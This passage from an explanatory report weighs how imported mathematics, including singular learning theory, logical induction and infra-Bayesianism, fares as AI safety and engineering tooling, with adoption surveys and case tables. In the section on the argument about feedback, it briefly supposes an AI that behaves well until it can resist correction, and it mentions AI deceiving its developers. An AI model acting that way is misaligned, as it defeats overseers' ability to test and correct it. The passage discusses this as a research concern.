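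Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to find training strings that would raise λ for one rule more than for the other. Strings like (()))), which are properly nested except for two extra closing brackets, raised it for Nested. Both rules reject such strings, so adding them gave the networks no direct evidence about which rule was intended. On average, networks trained on the original data gave the Nested answer on 31% of the revealing strings. When Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks with extra strings like (()))), all of them learned Equal-Count, and the average fell to 0.4%.

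A second set of strings, meant to favour Nested, raised the average, as intended, to 49.7%. The strings were supposed to raise λ for Equal-Count, but they lowered it for both rules, and more for Nested.

In another experiment, they changed the weight given to repeated phrases in training the 3-million-parameter language model. With a weight of zero, the components that continue repeated phrases hardly formed. With the normal weight, the model usually had one such component, and with four times the weight it often had three. Both experiments used ordinary training as the comparison, not a simpler way of choosing the examples. Even without SLT, someone who wanted more of these components might well have thought of adding repeated phrases.

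### A reward model that liked long answers

The first practical use came in September 2026. A *reward model* scores answers so that developers can train a chatbot to give better ones, and many reward models give longer answers higher scores than they deserve. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, reweighted 74,508 pairs of answers and retrained a 9-billion-parameter reward model. They measured its bias with RM-Bench, a benchmark in which the model must pick the better of two answers. The longer or more heavily formatted answer is the worse one in the "hard" part and the better one in the "easy" part.

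| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |

The model became much less biased but no more accurate overall. It also lost 1.4 percentage points on a separate benchmark. The same weights worked about as well on smaller and larger models from the same family, but on a model from a different family they added only 2.8 points on the hard part.

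Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler baseline, reweighting the pairs by length alone. It performed far worse because it overcorrected and lowered scores more on the separate benchmark. They also quoted results for SteerRM, a method that suppresses formatting features inside a finished model. Its best gain on the hard part was 13.2 points, compared with 14.2 for patterning, though on a different reward model. SteerRM needs no retraining, while patterning required retraining and about 2,000 hours on high-end processors to calculate the susceptibilities.

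Patterning has the advantage that engineers can inspect the weights it gives to training pairs. Accuracy had dropped by 44.1 points on easy questions that a chatbot should answer instead of refusing. Wang and colleagues traced this to 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the chosen answer was much longer. When they reset the weights of those pairs to normal, the drop shrank to 13.3 points.

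The closest established method is the *influence function*, which estimates how single training examples affect a model. Susceptibilities are a Bayesian version of it, but no known study directly compares the two on this task. The algebraic geometry also had only an indirect role. The researchers targeted the model's losses on RM-Bench, so the calculation did not use λ. SLT provided a proof that the estimated susceptibilities become accurate in a certain limit.

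### The untested step

These experiments are good evidence that researchers can use the data to change what a network learns. They do not show whether researchers can predict how a network will behave in untested situations by measuring its internal structure, and the alignment argument depends on that ability.

When Wang and Murfet measured susceptibilities in 30 networks for the bracket task, they already knew which rule each network had learned because they had tested the network on the revealing strings. The developers of a powerful AI system would have no such test for the behaviour they fear most. If they had one, they would use it instead. For the reward model, both the target and the main test of success came from RM-Bench. In a convincing experiment, researchers would take several language models with equal test scores, predict from their internal structure which will misbehave in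 a new setting, and only then test them in that setting.

### How much of it is curvature?

Simpler measures of a network's structure already exist. Sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, break a network's activity into recognisable features. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used susceptibilities to find groups in one small language model, and Wang and Murfet report that half of these groups match sparse autoencoder features in a model five times as large. This match is reassuring, but it doesn't show that susceptibilities add anything to what sparse autoencoders already find.

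Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, made the most careful comparison. Working at UCLA, independently of Timaeus, they studied how a language model with a billion parameters matches brackets. They identified the components responsible by switching off parts of the model. Then they estimated λ for all 144 components and compared it with ordinary curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises when the parameters move a little.

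Ranking the finished model's components by estimated λ gave a similar order to ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text. For small movements that preserved the model's predictions, curvature typically accounted for all but about 0.03% of the estimate.

Ji and colleagues also found a problem with the usual random walk. Under standard settings, it moved each parameter by several times its typical size, which changed the model's predictions. When the pull was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected the pull instead of the model. In its 2024 review, Timaeus wrote that scaling its techniques to models with billions of parameters had eliminated its main concerns about tractability, a conclusion that now looks premature.

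Unlike curvature and the other short-range measures, the long walk's estimate tracked the model's growing ability to represent how far back the last unmatched bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46. So λ as researchers usually estimate it may contain useful information, but it is unclear how much of that information comes from singularities.

### Finite data and real training

Vaintrob thinks that little of it does. The free energy formula is exact only in the limit of infinite data and a fixed number of parameters, while real networks have an enormous number of parameters. In the worst case, the data needed to guarantee the formula's accuracy grows exponentially with that number. Exact singularities are also fragile. In the tiny network, adding 0.000001 × (*w*₁² + *w*₂²) to *K* leaves (0, 0) as the only perfect setting, and λ jumps from ½ to 1.

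With 10,000 examples, however, the extra term changes *nK* by at most 0.02 while the parameters stay between −1 and 1, so Bayesian learning would behave almost as if λ were still ½. The theorem's infinite-data answer is then the wrong one for an engineer, and an estimate from a random walk is more useful.

This rescue works only if the real loss is close enough to a singular one, and Vaintrob gives two cases where it is not. The first is approximating a large matrix by a product of smaller ones. SLT gives a clear prediction if the matrix acts strongly in some directions and not at all in the rest, but in real networks the strength falls off gradually, and the prediction fails even as a rough approximation. The second is modular addition, where singularities do not control the free energy, and a different theory, which treats the neurons as random draws from a shared distribution, predicts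 it correctly. Vaintrob admires much of Timaeus's experimental work but says its results are not "properly SLT results", because they rely on general links between statistics and physics that hold without singularities.

Real training also differs from Bayesian learning in that it follows a single path downhill through the loss. Wang and Murfet describe the idea that the two favour the same solutions as a hypothesis. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, likewise calls the link to ordinary training conjectural. *Initial Quick Thoughts on Singular Learning Theory* (2025) adds that developers usually stop training large models long before they settle at a minimum. If training stops early, even a regular model would leave many settings plausible, so finding many good settings is not in itself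 evidence of singularities.

SLT's defenders reply mainly with experiments. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite small networks that first approached a general solution with a low λ and later moved to a memorised one with a higher λ. The formula predicts the same order for Bayesian learning as data increases. The bracket experiment also used ordinary training, and the networks moved in the predicted direction. These results support the theory's predictions about the direction of a change, but not its numerical predictions. The small-gain theorem also starts from an imperfect model, but it specifies how large an error it can tolerate. SLT has no comparable limit that engineers could check for a real network.

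In 2023, Murfet debated the theory with Joar Skalse, a co-author of the guaranteed safe AI proposal, under Skalse's post *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*. Skalse argued that SLT does not explain why neural networks in particular handle new data so well. Murfet agreed, and said that some people wrongly believed it did. He thought the theory was useful for explaining how structure emerges during training.

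SLT gets adoption level 2 because its methods have worked on real language models and improved one real reward model on a known bias. It has no lag figure because nobody is known to use these methods routinely outside research. SLT would reach level 3 if its methods beat influence functions with the same computing budget and reward model, on a benchmark that neither had used for tuning. Money should not be the obstacle, since Timaeus's leaders have helped to found Resolution, a larger organisation that described its funding in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*.

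## Mathematical theories of ideal agents: logical induction and infra-Bayesianism

Singular learning theory describes networks that developers already train. Other alignment researchers start by trying to define how an ideal agent would reason and act. They hope engineers can later design real systems to approximate that definition, or check systems against it.

The usual ideal agent applies Bayesian learning to hypotheses about the world and picks the action with the best average result. No real agent can do this, partly because a Bayesian agent has to know every logical consequence of its beliefs at once. For example, if the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, the agent must be as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything, because both follow from the rules of arithmetic.

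The agent's list of hypotheses also has to include the truth, an assumption called *realizability*. Suppose Alice and Bob play a game, and each tries to learn the other's strategy from a list of candidates. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, point out that a strategy that does well against everything on the list may not be on the list. If Bob plays a strategy that is missing from the list, realizability fails for Alice.

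Logical induction is a theory of how to reason about logical statements before they have been proved or disproved, while infra-Bayesianism covers how to act when none of an agent's hypotheses describes the whole world.

### Prices that no trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) treats an agent's beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence pays $1 if it is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means the agent gives the sentence a 70% probability. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more theorems, and traders buy and sell shares at the agent's prices.

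Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents, and deduction proves the sentence on day 10. A trader who buys one share a day never has more than $5 at risk and makes 50 cents on every share, so the total profit grows without limit. Traders can also profit from inconsistent prices without knowing which sentences are true. If A costs 20 cents, B costs 30 cents, and deduction has proved that at least one of them is true, then one share of each costs 50 cents and the pair is worth at least $1.

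A trader's holdings on a given day have one value for each way of labelling sentences true or false that is consistent with what deduction has proved by then. The trader *exploits* the market if these values, taken over all days, are bounded below but not above. A *logical inductor* is a market that no efficient trader exploits. A trader is efficient if its strategy for day *n* can be computed in time polynomial in *n*. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

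Many good habits of reasoning follow from this condition. If a quick program can list a series of theorems, their prices must approach $1, even if each proof takes far longer to find. Otherwise, a trader could use the program to make money. If nobody can efficiently predict the distant digits of π, the price of "the *n*th digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

A logical inductor revises its prices forever, and this is probably unavoidable. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) proved in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that several natural ways of assigning final probabilities to the sentences of arithmetic produce numbers that no program can compute. A logical inductor avoids this problem because it only has to compute each day's prices, not the final probabilities.

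### Why the construction is too slow to run

The proof combines a growing number of traders into a single firm, limiting each trader's budget and giving less weight to those who join later. On day n, the agent finds prices at which the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The firm's total gain therefore stays below 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1, so neither the firm nor any trader in it can exploit the market.

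Such prices exist because of Brouwer's fixed point theorem, a result in topology from the early twentieth century. It states that any continuous map from a solid cube to itself leaves at least one point where it was. A list of prices between $0 and $1 is a point in a cube with one dimension per sentence, and we can move it as follows:

new price = old price + number of shares the firm would buy at the old prices

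Sales count as negative orders, and a price that would go below $0 or above $1 stops at that limit. The theorem applies because the rules require every trader's orders to change continuously with the prices. At a fixed point, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that cost nothing, so it can't make money. For example, if the firm's order for some sentence is 0.8 minus the price, the fixed point is 80 cents, where it doesn't trade.

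Brouwer's theorem gives no quick way to find this point, so the algorithm tries one list of prices after another. With 20 sentences and prices in whole cents, there are about 10⁴⁰ lists, and checking each one can require going through 2²⁰ (about a million) combinations of true and false. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use."

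The other problem is that the guarantee has no deadline, and a faster computer would not solve this. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that no program can calculate, for every provable sentence, a day by which its price will be close to $1 and stay there. Such a program would let us decide which sentences are provable, which is impossible for the same kind of reason that the halting problem is undecidable. An engineer who saw a price of 60 cents would have no general way to tell how far it was from its final value.

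### Choosing by the worst distribution

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It is part of Kosoy's *learning-theoretic agenda*, which approaches alignment through the mathematics of learning. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave part of the world unspecified, because it is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. The agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set. In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), the expected value of a payoff *f* under a set Ψ is

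𝔼_Ψ[*f*] = the smallest value of 𝔼_μ[*f*] for any distribution μ in Ψ

Suppose we know only that between 30% and 60% of the balls in one urn are red. In a second urn, exactly 40% are red. Bet A pays $10 if a ball drawn from the first urn is red, and Bet B pays $10 if a ball drawn from the second urn is red.

| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, with every share from 0.3 to 0.6 equally likely | $4.50 | $4 | A |
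| Worst case | $3 | $4 | B |

A Bayesian who expected a share of 0.35 would value A at $3.50 and choose B, so the Bayesian choice depends on a prior that the known facts don't determine. The worst-case rule can be applied here without a prior, but it costs an average of 50 cents per bet if the even prior is right.

An infra-Bayesian agent can also learn which set is correct. Suppose a second hypothesis puts the share in the first urn between 0.5 and 0.7, and somebody may change the share before each draw but must keep it within the true range. An agent that knew the range could guarantee an average of $4 a round under the first hypothesis, by choosing B, and $5 under the second, by choosing A. The learner's *regret* is how far its expected total falls short of that guarantee. If regret grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards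 zero.

Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) explain the theory's own rule for updating on evidence in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*. Suppose a red ball pays $4 and any other ball leads to a choice that pays *x*. If the share of red balls is *p*, the plan is worth 4*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*. After drawing a ball that isn't red, a Bayesian ignores the $4, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps 4*p* as a fixed amount and 1 − *p* as the weight on *x*. It therefore compares its options just as it did when it made the plan. Otherwise the worst value of *p* might change partway through, and the agent might abandon a plan it had good reason to choose.

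Logical induction clearly uses imported mathematics, since Brouwer's theorem came from topology. Infra-Bayesianism is a less clear case, because it uses measure theory and convex geometry but its central idea came from decision theory. Daniel Ellsberg, Isaac Levi and Peter Walley had all worked on sets of probabilities, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler derived the worst-case rule from axioms about preferences in 1989.

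### Toy programs and language models

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), Kosoy proved that square-root regret is possible for one class of repeated bets, but left open when a computer could achieve it efficiently. Appel and Kosoy extended the theory to some forms of reinforcement learning, but they also gave no efficient algorithm.

In October 2026, Kosoy and Pathak found an efficient algorithm for a special case in which the possible actions and the possible outcomes each form a ball and linear equations connect them. Over *T* rounds, their method had a regret of about *T*^(2/3), which the AI model GPT-6 Astra improved to about √*T*. For a million rounds, this lowers regret from 10,000 to 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But they also proved that small changes, such as replacing the ball of outcomes with a simplex (the many-dimensional version of a triangle), make the problem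 NP-hard, so the changed problem probably has no efficient algorithm. This is discouraging because the possible probability distributions over any finite list of outcomes form a simplex.

Aryal and colleagues, a team of 15 that does not include Kosoy or Appel, wrote what they call the first working infra-Bayesian program for reinforcement learning. In their main experiment, an agent chooses repeatedly between two slot machines that pay 1 with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In some worlds, the 0.7 machine is a trap that occasionally costs 1,000. The table compares the infra-Bayesian agent with a Bayesian agent that always picks the machine with the higher expected payoff. Regret is how much less an agent earns than one that knows which world it is in.

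| Worlds with a trap | Bayesian agent's estimate | Median regret, Bayesian | Median regret, infra-Bayesian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 9.6 |
| 99% | 1% | 609.6 | 9.6 |
| 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 39.6 |

The infra-Bayesian agent is well protected against a badly wrong prior, but in mostly safe worlds it has about 100 times the regret of a Bayesian agent with a correct prior. H∞ control involves a similar tradeoff between worst-case and average performance. The experiment did not include robust reinforcement learning, an established method that also plans for the worst environment in a set, so it doesn't show whether the new theory adds anything to that method.

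The team also tried Newcomb's problem, in which the world responds to a prediction of what the agent will do. An open box holds $1, and a predictor puts $10 in a closed box only if it expects the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the closed box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α, so the first choice is better when α is above 0.55. The program chose correctly above and below this threshold, but the team had given it the payoffs and α, so the test required no learning.

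Logical induction has attracted interest outside the group that invented it. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, presents it to mathematicians as a way for a program to estimate what another program will do before it can prove anything. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, trained language models with up to 7 billion parameters against simulated traders. If a model gives both a claim and its negation a probability of 60%, a trader can sell one share of each for $1.20 in total and will have to pay out exactly $1.

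Before this training, traders could guarantee a profit of up to 0.15 per unit staked, mostly by rewording questions or negating claims. Training reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about 100, but half the runs ended with uninformative answers. A second term in the training objective, which rewarded accurate probabilities, fixed this without reducing accuracy on the task. The method did not reduce factual errors, and the largest model became nearly certain of most of its answers, which makes part of its consistency less impressive because a model can be consistent, certain and wrong.

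Dragonevskiy names logical induction as one source of the idea, but these traders bet on only a few related claims at a time, and the method uses neither Brouwer's theorem nor a logical inductor. The underlying argument, that a rational person's odds should not allow a guaranteed loss, dates from the 1930s.

### The argument about feedback

Critics of research on ideal agents say that it lacks feedback. A theorem can be correct and still describe nothing that anyone will build, and researchers who never compare their theory with a real system may not notice. They add that people remember the few pieces of pure mathematics that became useful and forget the rest. The critics also say that researchers could get feedback even though powerful agents don't exist yet, because today's language models already behave somewhat like agents and are easy to test.

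Defenders answer that experiments cannot settle some questions before the answers matter. For example, an AI that behaved well only until it could resist correction would pass every earlier test. Defenders also argue that theory has already shaped experimental work on alignment, but their examples vary in quality.

One example is *goal misgeneralization*, in which a system learns a goal that fits its training but pursues the wrong thing in a new situation. Defenders trace this idea to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it. The two are related, but goals can misgeneralize even when the measure used in training was right. Goodhart's law also isn't a theorem, and it came from an economist writing about monetary policy.

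Defenders also cite interpretability, since much of that research aims to detect AI systems that deceive their developers. People worried about such deception before any model could attempt it, but they mostly argued their case without mathematics. Interpretability researchers then developed their methods largely by experimenting on networks.

*Quantilizers* are a properly mathematical example. A quantilizer picks at random from, say, the top 10% of the actions a person might take, rather than taking the single best one. Its expected harm is at most ten times that of a typical human action, even if it ranks the actions wrongly. But quantilizers came from the same theoretical field, so they are a case of theory leading to more theory.

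Defenders cite Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments as precedents. Turing is the better precedent because he defined computation before anyone had built a general-purpose electronic computer, whereas Einstein's theories made predictions that astronomers could check. Garrabrant and colleagues offer another precedent, Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor from the 1960s, which no computer can run. They note that its basic approach of consulting many experts and rewarding the accurate ones is now common in machine learning. This resemblance doesn't show that the practical methods came from Solomonoff.

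The alignment examples support the claim that thinking about hypothetical AI can raise questions worth testing, but they are weak evidence that raising those questions required abstract mathematics. Dragonevskiy's experiments are a better example than any of these, because Dragonevskiy at least credits one of the theories directly.

The critics also overstate their case. Kosoy and Pathak's hardness proofs provide feedback by showing which versions of the theory are probably too slow to use. Proofs can't show whether the definitions suit real AI systems, but researchers could test part of that now, for instance by comparing infra-Bayesian agents with robust reinforcement learning on the same tasks.

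### Grading a definition

Logical induction, as published in 2016, is at adoption level 0 because it consists of a theorem and an algorithm too slow to use. Infra-Bayesianism is at level 1 because of the toy programs that Aryal and colleagues wrote. Neither theory has a lag to report, ten years after the first paper on logical induction and six years after the first posts on infra-Bayesianism.

The adoption levels are a poor measure of these theories, which are mainly meant to explain what good reasoning is. An ideal can be useful even if nobody runs it, as Turing's proof about the halting problem is at level 0. A fairer test would be whether people outside the field use the theories to reject a design or predict a failure. Logical induction and infra-Bayesianism still do poorly on that test, since there is no known case of an AI developer changing a system because of either one.

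## Counts of how often imported mathematics reaches use

Eight hand-picked cases cannot show how often imported mathematics becomes a usable tool. That would take a census of every engineering paper from a given year, such as 1985, that borrowed a structure from pure mathematics to make a system safe, including forgotten ones, with each graded on whether the import is a usable tool today. No such census is known. The nearest substitutes are counts of published applications of topology, engineers' opinions of control methods, the research behind successful inventions, and citations from patents.

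### Published applications of topology

Topological data analysis uses tools such as persistent homology to describe the shape of a data set. *DONUT* (Giunti, Lazovskis and Rieck, 2023) describes a database of papers that apply topological data analysis to practical problems. The database includes only publications and preprints that use these tools to analyse data. Robot planners based on cube complexes would not qualify, because they don't analyse data.

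The curators give some entries a further label. "Confirm" means that the findings agree with those of existing methods. "Innovate" means that the findings were new to the field of application, for instance because topology extracted more information from the same data or handled data that other methods could not. The curators used "innovate" only when a result was unquestionably new. In 2023, 58 of the 431 entries (13%) had that label. The database, *DONUT* (Giunti, Lazovskis and Rieck, 2022), had grown to 550 entries by July 2026, but no newer count of the label is known.

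The 13% may understate the share of new results, because the strict rule leaves out doubtful cases. It is probably too high as a success rate for attempts, since a biologist who tries persistent homology, finds nothing and goes back to ordinary statistics seldom writes a paper about it. Most such attempts are therefore missing from the 431.

The collection also has a promotional purpose. Giunti and colleagues recommend it for grant applications, where researchers need examples of a method's uses, and *DONUT: Database of Original & Non-Theoretical Uses of Topology* states that the primary goal is to show that the field has real-world applications. To their credit, the curators were strict despite this, but they were still looking for applications. Their list grew from about 30 papers in 2020 to over 300 in 2022 partly because one colleague donated more than a hundred from his own collection,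 so the growth reflects collecting more than adoption.

A new result may also never reach routine use. Gunnar Carlsson, the Stanford topologist who worked on evasion paths with Adams, gave one reason in his 2014 Stanford eCorner talk *Shaping the Future of Data*. A theorist can move a little way towards practice, publish in an applied journal, "declare victory" and go back to theory. Carlsson preferred to start from a problem and add only as much mathematics as it needed.

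### Ayasdi

Carlsson and his former student Gurjeet Singh were among the founders of Ayasdi, a company that grew out of a DARPA project at Stanford and sold software based on a method called Mapper.

Suppose a hospital has records of patients aged 20 to 70. Mapper can sort the patients into overlapping age bands, such as 20 to 50 and 40 to 70, and group similar patients within each band. It draws each group as a dot and joins two dots if their groups share a patient, which can happen because the bands overlap. An analyst then looks for clusters and branches in the network and asks what sets them apart.

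Skycak's *Mapper Use-Cases at Ayasdi* describes networks built from the genes of 272 breast cancer patients and from 5 million medical claims, the latter to find out why insurers had refused some of the claims. All six of its references are Ayasdi's own material. It reports no comparison with ordinary clustering, and there is no known independent test of the product.

Even a good result in such a test would be hard to credit to topology because, as Singh explained in the 2014 talk, the software ran data through hundreds of machine-learning algorithms and combined their results. In May 2019 Ayasdi (2019) announced that it had joined SymphonyAI, a $1 billion investment group, and would become Symphony AyasdiAI. The announcement described its core intellectual property as "unsupervised learning and explainable Artificial Intelligence" and did not mention topology.

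Ayasdi had paying clients, so people who had not invented the method were using it. This is some evidence that a method imported from topology can reach level 4 in business analytics, where a misleading picture costs money, but it is not evidence about safety engineering.

### Control engineers rate their own methods

Control theory has something closer to a survey of users. The International Federation of Automatic Control (IFAC) has an industry committee, most of whose members work in industry or have spent much of their careers there. Tariq Samad published the committee's first survey, which had 23 respondents, in 2017. *The Industry-Academia split in Control Systems* (Thapliyal, 2019) reports that respondents ranked PID control first for impact and model predictive control second. Nonlinear, adaptive, robust and hybrid control came last, in that order.

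The committee repeated the survey in March 2018, and 66 of its 77 members replied. The table combines figures from *Industry Engagement with Control Research* (Samad, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) and IFAC (2019).

| Method | High impact now | Low or no impact now | High impact expected in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 91% | 0% | 78% |
| Model predictive | 62% | 11% | 85% |
| Robust | 26% | 35% | 42% |
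| Nonlinear | 21% | 44% | 42% |
| Hybrid | 11% | 68% | 33% |

Model predictive control repeatedly uses a model of the plant to plan a short way ahead. Samad and colleagues point out that it came from industry rather than academic theory. Hybrid control deals with systems that combine continuous motion with sudden switches. Robust control is the only method in the table that this comparison has graded as an import, and about 17 of the 66 respondents thought its impact was high.

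That 26% is a share of respondents, so it doesn't measure the chance that imported mathematics succeeds. The share also varies by industry. Among the 14 respondents with aerospace backgrounds, 36% rated the impact of robust control as high, compared with 9% of the 34 from process industries, such as oil refining and chemicals. This fits the evidence from Airbus, though the aerospace figure represents only five people.

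Samad and colleagues thought the ratings partly reflected ignorance. Several committee members knew of products that used advanced control without publicity, and companies often have reasons to keep quiet. Counting the controllers in a finished product would also miss some uses. Airliners still fly with PID loops, but engineers use advanced methods extensively to design and check them.

The forecasts look less reliable than the ratings. Adaptive control changes its own settings as the plant changes. Respondents expected the share rating it as high-impact to rise from 18% to 44%. Six years later, Hägglund and Guzmán wrote in *Give us PID controllers and we can control the world* that the use of adaptive control in industry "is rare today" and that PID covered more than 90% of industrial control. They were arguing for PID at a conference devoted to it, but *The people behind feedback and machines*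 (2026) also reports that the overwhelming majority of basic control loops in the process industries use PID.

### Working backwards from weapons

Governments have tried to count the practical results of research on a larger scale. For *Project Hindsight* (1969), a study by the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, teams of specialists examined 20 weapons and other military systems, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. They looked for science and technology that earlier systems with the same job had lacked, and traced it to 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

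The teams classed 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Only 0.3%, or about two events, came from undirected science, meaning research to expand knowledge rather than to solve an assigned problem. Pure mathematics would normally belong in that category.

The National Science Foundation, which funds much undirected research, commissioned a reply to Hindsight. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced five innovations, including the video tape recorder and the oral contraceptive, without a fixed limit on how far back to look. It concluded that research with no practical mission had been much more important than Hindsight implied. About 75–80% of that research had taken place 15 to 20 years or more before the innovation.

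Hindsight considered only work done since the Second World War, a window of about 20 years. The three older imports each took longer than that to go from the first engineering paper to routine use, so a study looking back about 20 years from routine use would have missed all three papers.

The window is only part of the explanation, however. If it had cut off a large body of slightly older work, the number of events should have risen towards its earliest years, but the number fell steeply. Two other choices understated the contribution of basic science. Hindsight did not count anything a new weapon shared with its predecessor, which excluded mathematics that engineers had already absorbed. It also gave every event equal weight, although one of the few from basic science was the transistor.

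TRACES also had weaknesses. It covered only five innovations, and Lane (2023), in *H*, a chapter comparing the two projects, calls the Foundation's studies "very unscientific" and an attempt to discredit Hindsight in advance. Each agency's count favoured the kind of research it paid for. Both had to decide what to call an event and where to stop looking, so this doesn't prove bad faith, but it is a reason not to rely on either result.

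A more serious problem for judging imported mathematics is that both projects started from successful products and traced the research behind them. A funder needs to know what share of research leads to a product. If two of 710 useful events came from undirected science, its success rate could still be high or low, depending on how much undirected science was done.

### Citation chains from papers to patents

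In *The dual frontier* (2017), Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones followed citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles instead of choosing innovations by hand. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance 1, a paper cited by that paper is at distance 2, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were connected to a later patent by a chain of citations, typically two to four steps long. Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents.

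The 80% is weak evidence of use, because long citation chains form easily. If every paper cites 30 others, a patent that cites one paper is connected to as many as 30³ = 27,000 papers at distance 4. Many of those citations will be passing mentions in an introduction. A patent also doesn't prove use, since companies patent many things they never sell. The distances do support the modest claim that mathematics usually reaches inventions through other fields, which fits the long lags of the older imports.

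### How little six cases can show

Three of the six engineering cases are usable tools. If the six were a random sample of all imports, the usual 95% interval for the success rate would run from about 12% to 88%. The interval excludes any rate that would give less than a 2.5% chance of three or more successes, or less than a 2.5% chance of three or fewer. If a stricter grader judged Airbus's use of robust control too narrow to count as routine, two successes would remain, and the interval would be about 4% to 78%. Estimating a rate near one half to within ten percentage points would take roughly 100 random cases.

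The same kind of calculation for DONUT's 58 entries out of 431 gives a narrow interval, about 10% to 17%. This interval accounts only for chance. It leaves out the failed attempts that nobody published, and a large sample does not correct that selection bias.

The six cases were not random either, and *survivorship*, the tendency of successes to stay visible while failures disappear, can distort a small list badly. Imagine 100 imports, of which 10 became usable tools. A researcher looking for examples hears of nine of the 10 successes but only nine of the 90 failures. Half of her list consists of successes, although the true rate is 10%. In terms of odds:

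observed odds = true odds × (chance of hearing of a success ÷ chance of hearing of a failure)

Here that is (10/90) × (0.9/0.1) = 1, or even odds. Three successes in six are therefore compatible with a true rate of 10%. They are also compatible with 2%, since the older cases were included only because industry uses them.

The bias against young imports has the opposite effect. The topology cases are between 10 and 24 years old, measured from the papers or workshop where the engineering work began, and the shortest lag among the older imports is 27 years. But age explains only part of the difference. Robust control had flown on several spacecraft by age 24, while the coverage test has had no known field trial at age 21.

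Medical statisticians face a similar problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Their standard solution, *survival analysis*, counts each patient only for the years they were observed. Applied to these six imports, it would drop the three topology cases before the first success at 27 years. The three older cases all succeeded, so the method would predict that every import becomes a usable tool within 46 years. That prediction is absurd because the method corrects for the topology cases' youth by assuming the older cases are typical, and survivorship again undermines that assumption.

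### Rates for the adoption levels

The available counts do not support a defensible range for any adoption level. Nobody has counted the theorems and simulations at levels 0 and 1. DONUT includes only papers that analyse data, so it cannot show what share of imports reach level 2. Its 13% is the closest figure to a rate for level 3, but a result can be new to biology even if the method behind it was never fairly compared with the one biologists already use.

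The control surveys come closest to measuring level 4, but they measure how many people are impressed by a method rather than how many methods succeed. No count is relevant to level 5. Anyone estimating the probability that the next import will succeed will therefore have to rely on what it has in common with past successes and failures.

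## What separated the usable tools from the proofs of concept

The table compares the eight cases, taking the most widely adopted safety use of each kind of mathematics.

| Mathematics | First engineering paper | Level | Lag | Incumbent | Main assumption gap | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homology | 2005 | 1 | None yet | Locating the sensors | Radio ranges vary | DARPA, US Air Force |
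| Sheaves | 2016 | 2 | None yet | Kalman filter | Sensors can agree and be wrong | No industrial sponsor known |
| CAT(0) cube complexes | 2002 | 1 | None yet | Sampling-based planners, conflict-based search | Simplified robot mechanics | No industrial sponsor known |
| Lattice theory (Astrée) | 1977 | 5 | 27 years | Testing | Input ranges, compiler | French public bodies, with help from Airbus |
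| Operator theory (H∞ control) | 1981 | 4 | 34 years | PID and LQG control | Size of the modelling error | MathWorks for software, Airbus for its use |
| Type theory (CompCert) | 1972 | 4 | At most 46 years | Ordinary compilers | Description of the processor | AbsInt, in recent years |
| Singular learning theory | 2023 | 2 | None yet | Influence functions, curvature | Real training is not Bayesian | Coefficient Giving |
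| Ideal agents | 2016, 2020 | 0, 1 | None yet | Bayesian agents, robust reinforcement learning | Unlimited time or computing power | Research non-profits |

At least five things could plausibly explain why some of these became usable tools. Engineers may already have suffered a failure that the mathematics could address. Designers may have been able to make the theorem's assumptions true. Somebody may have turned the mathematics into software that a non-specialist could run. Somebody may have compared it early with a strong existing method. Or one user with a narrow problem may have kept working on it for years. The next table tests each explanation on every case, counting a comparison as early if it came within ten years of the first engineering paper.

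| Case | Failure came first | Assumptions enforceable | Usable software | Early comparison | Patient user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice theory | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Operator theory | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Type theory | No | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Homology | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Sheaves | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| CAT(0) cube complexes | No | Partly | Yes | No | No |
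| Singular learning theory | Partly | No | No | Yes | No |
| Ideal agents | No | No | No | Partly | No |

### Exceptions to the five explanations

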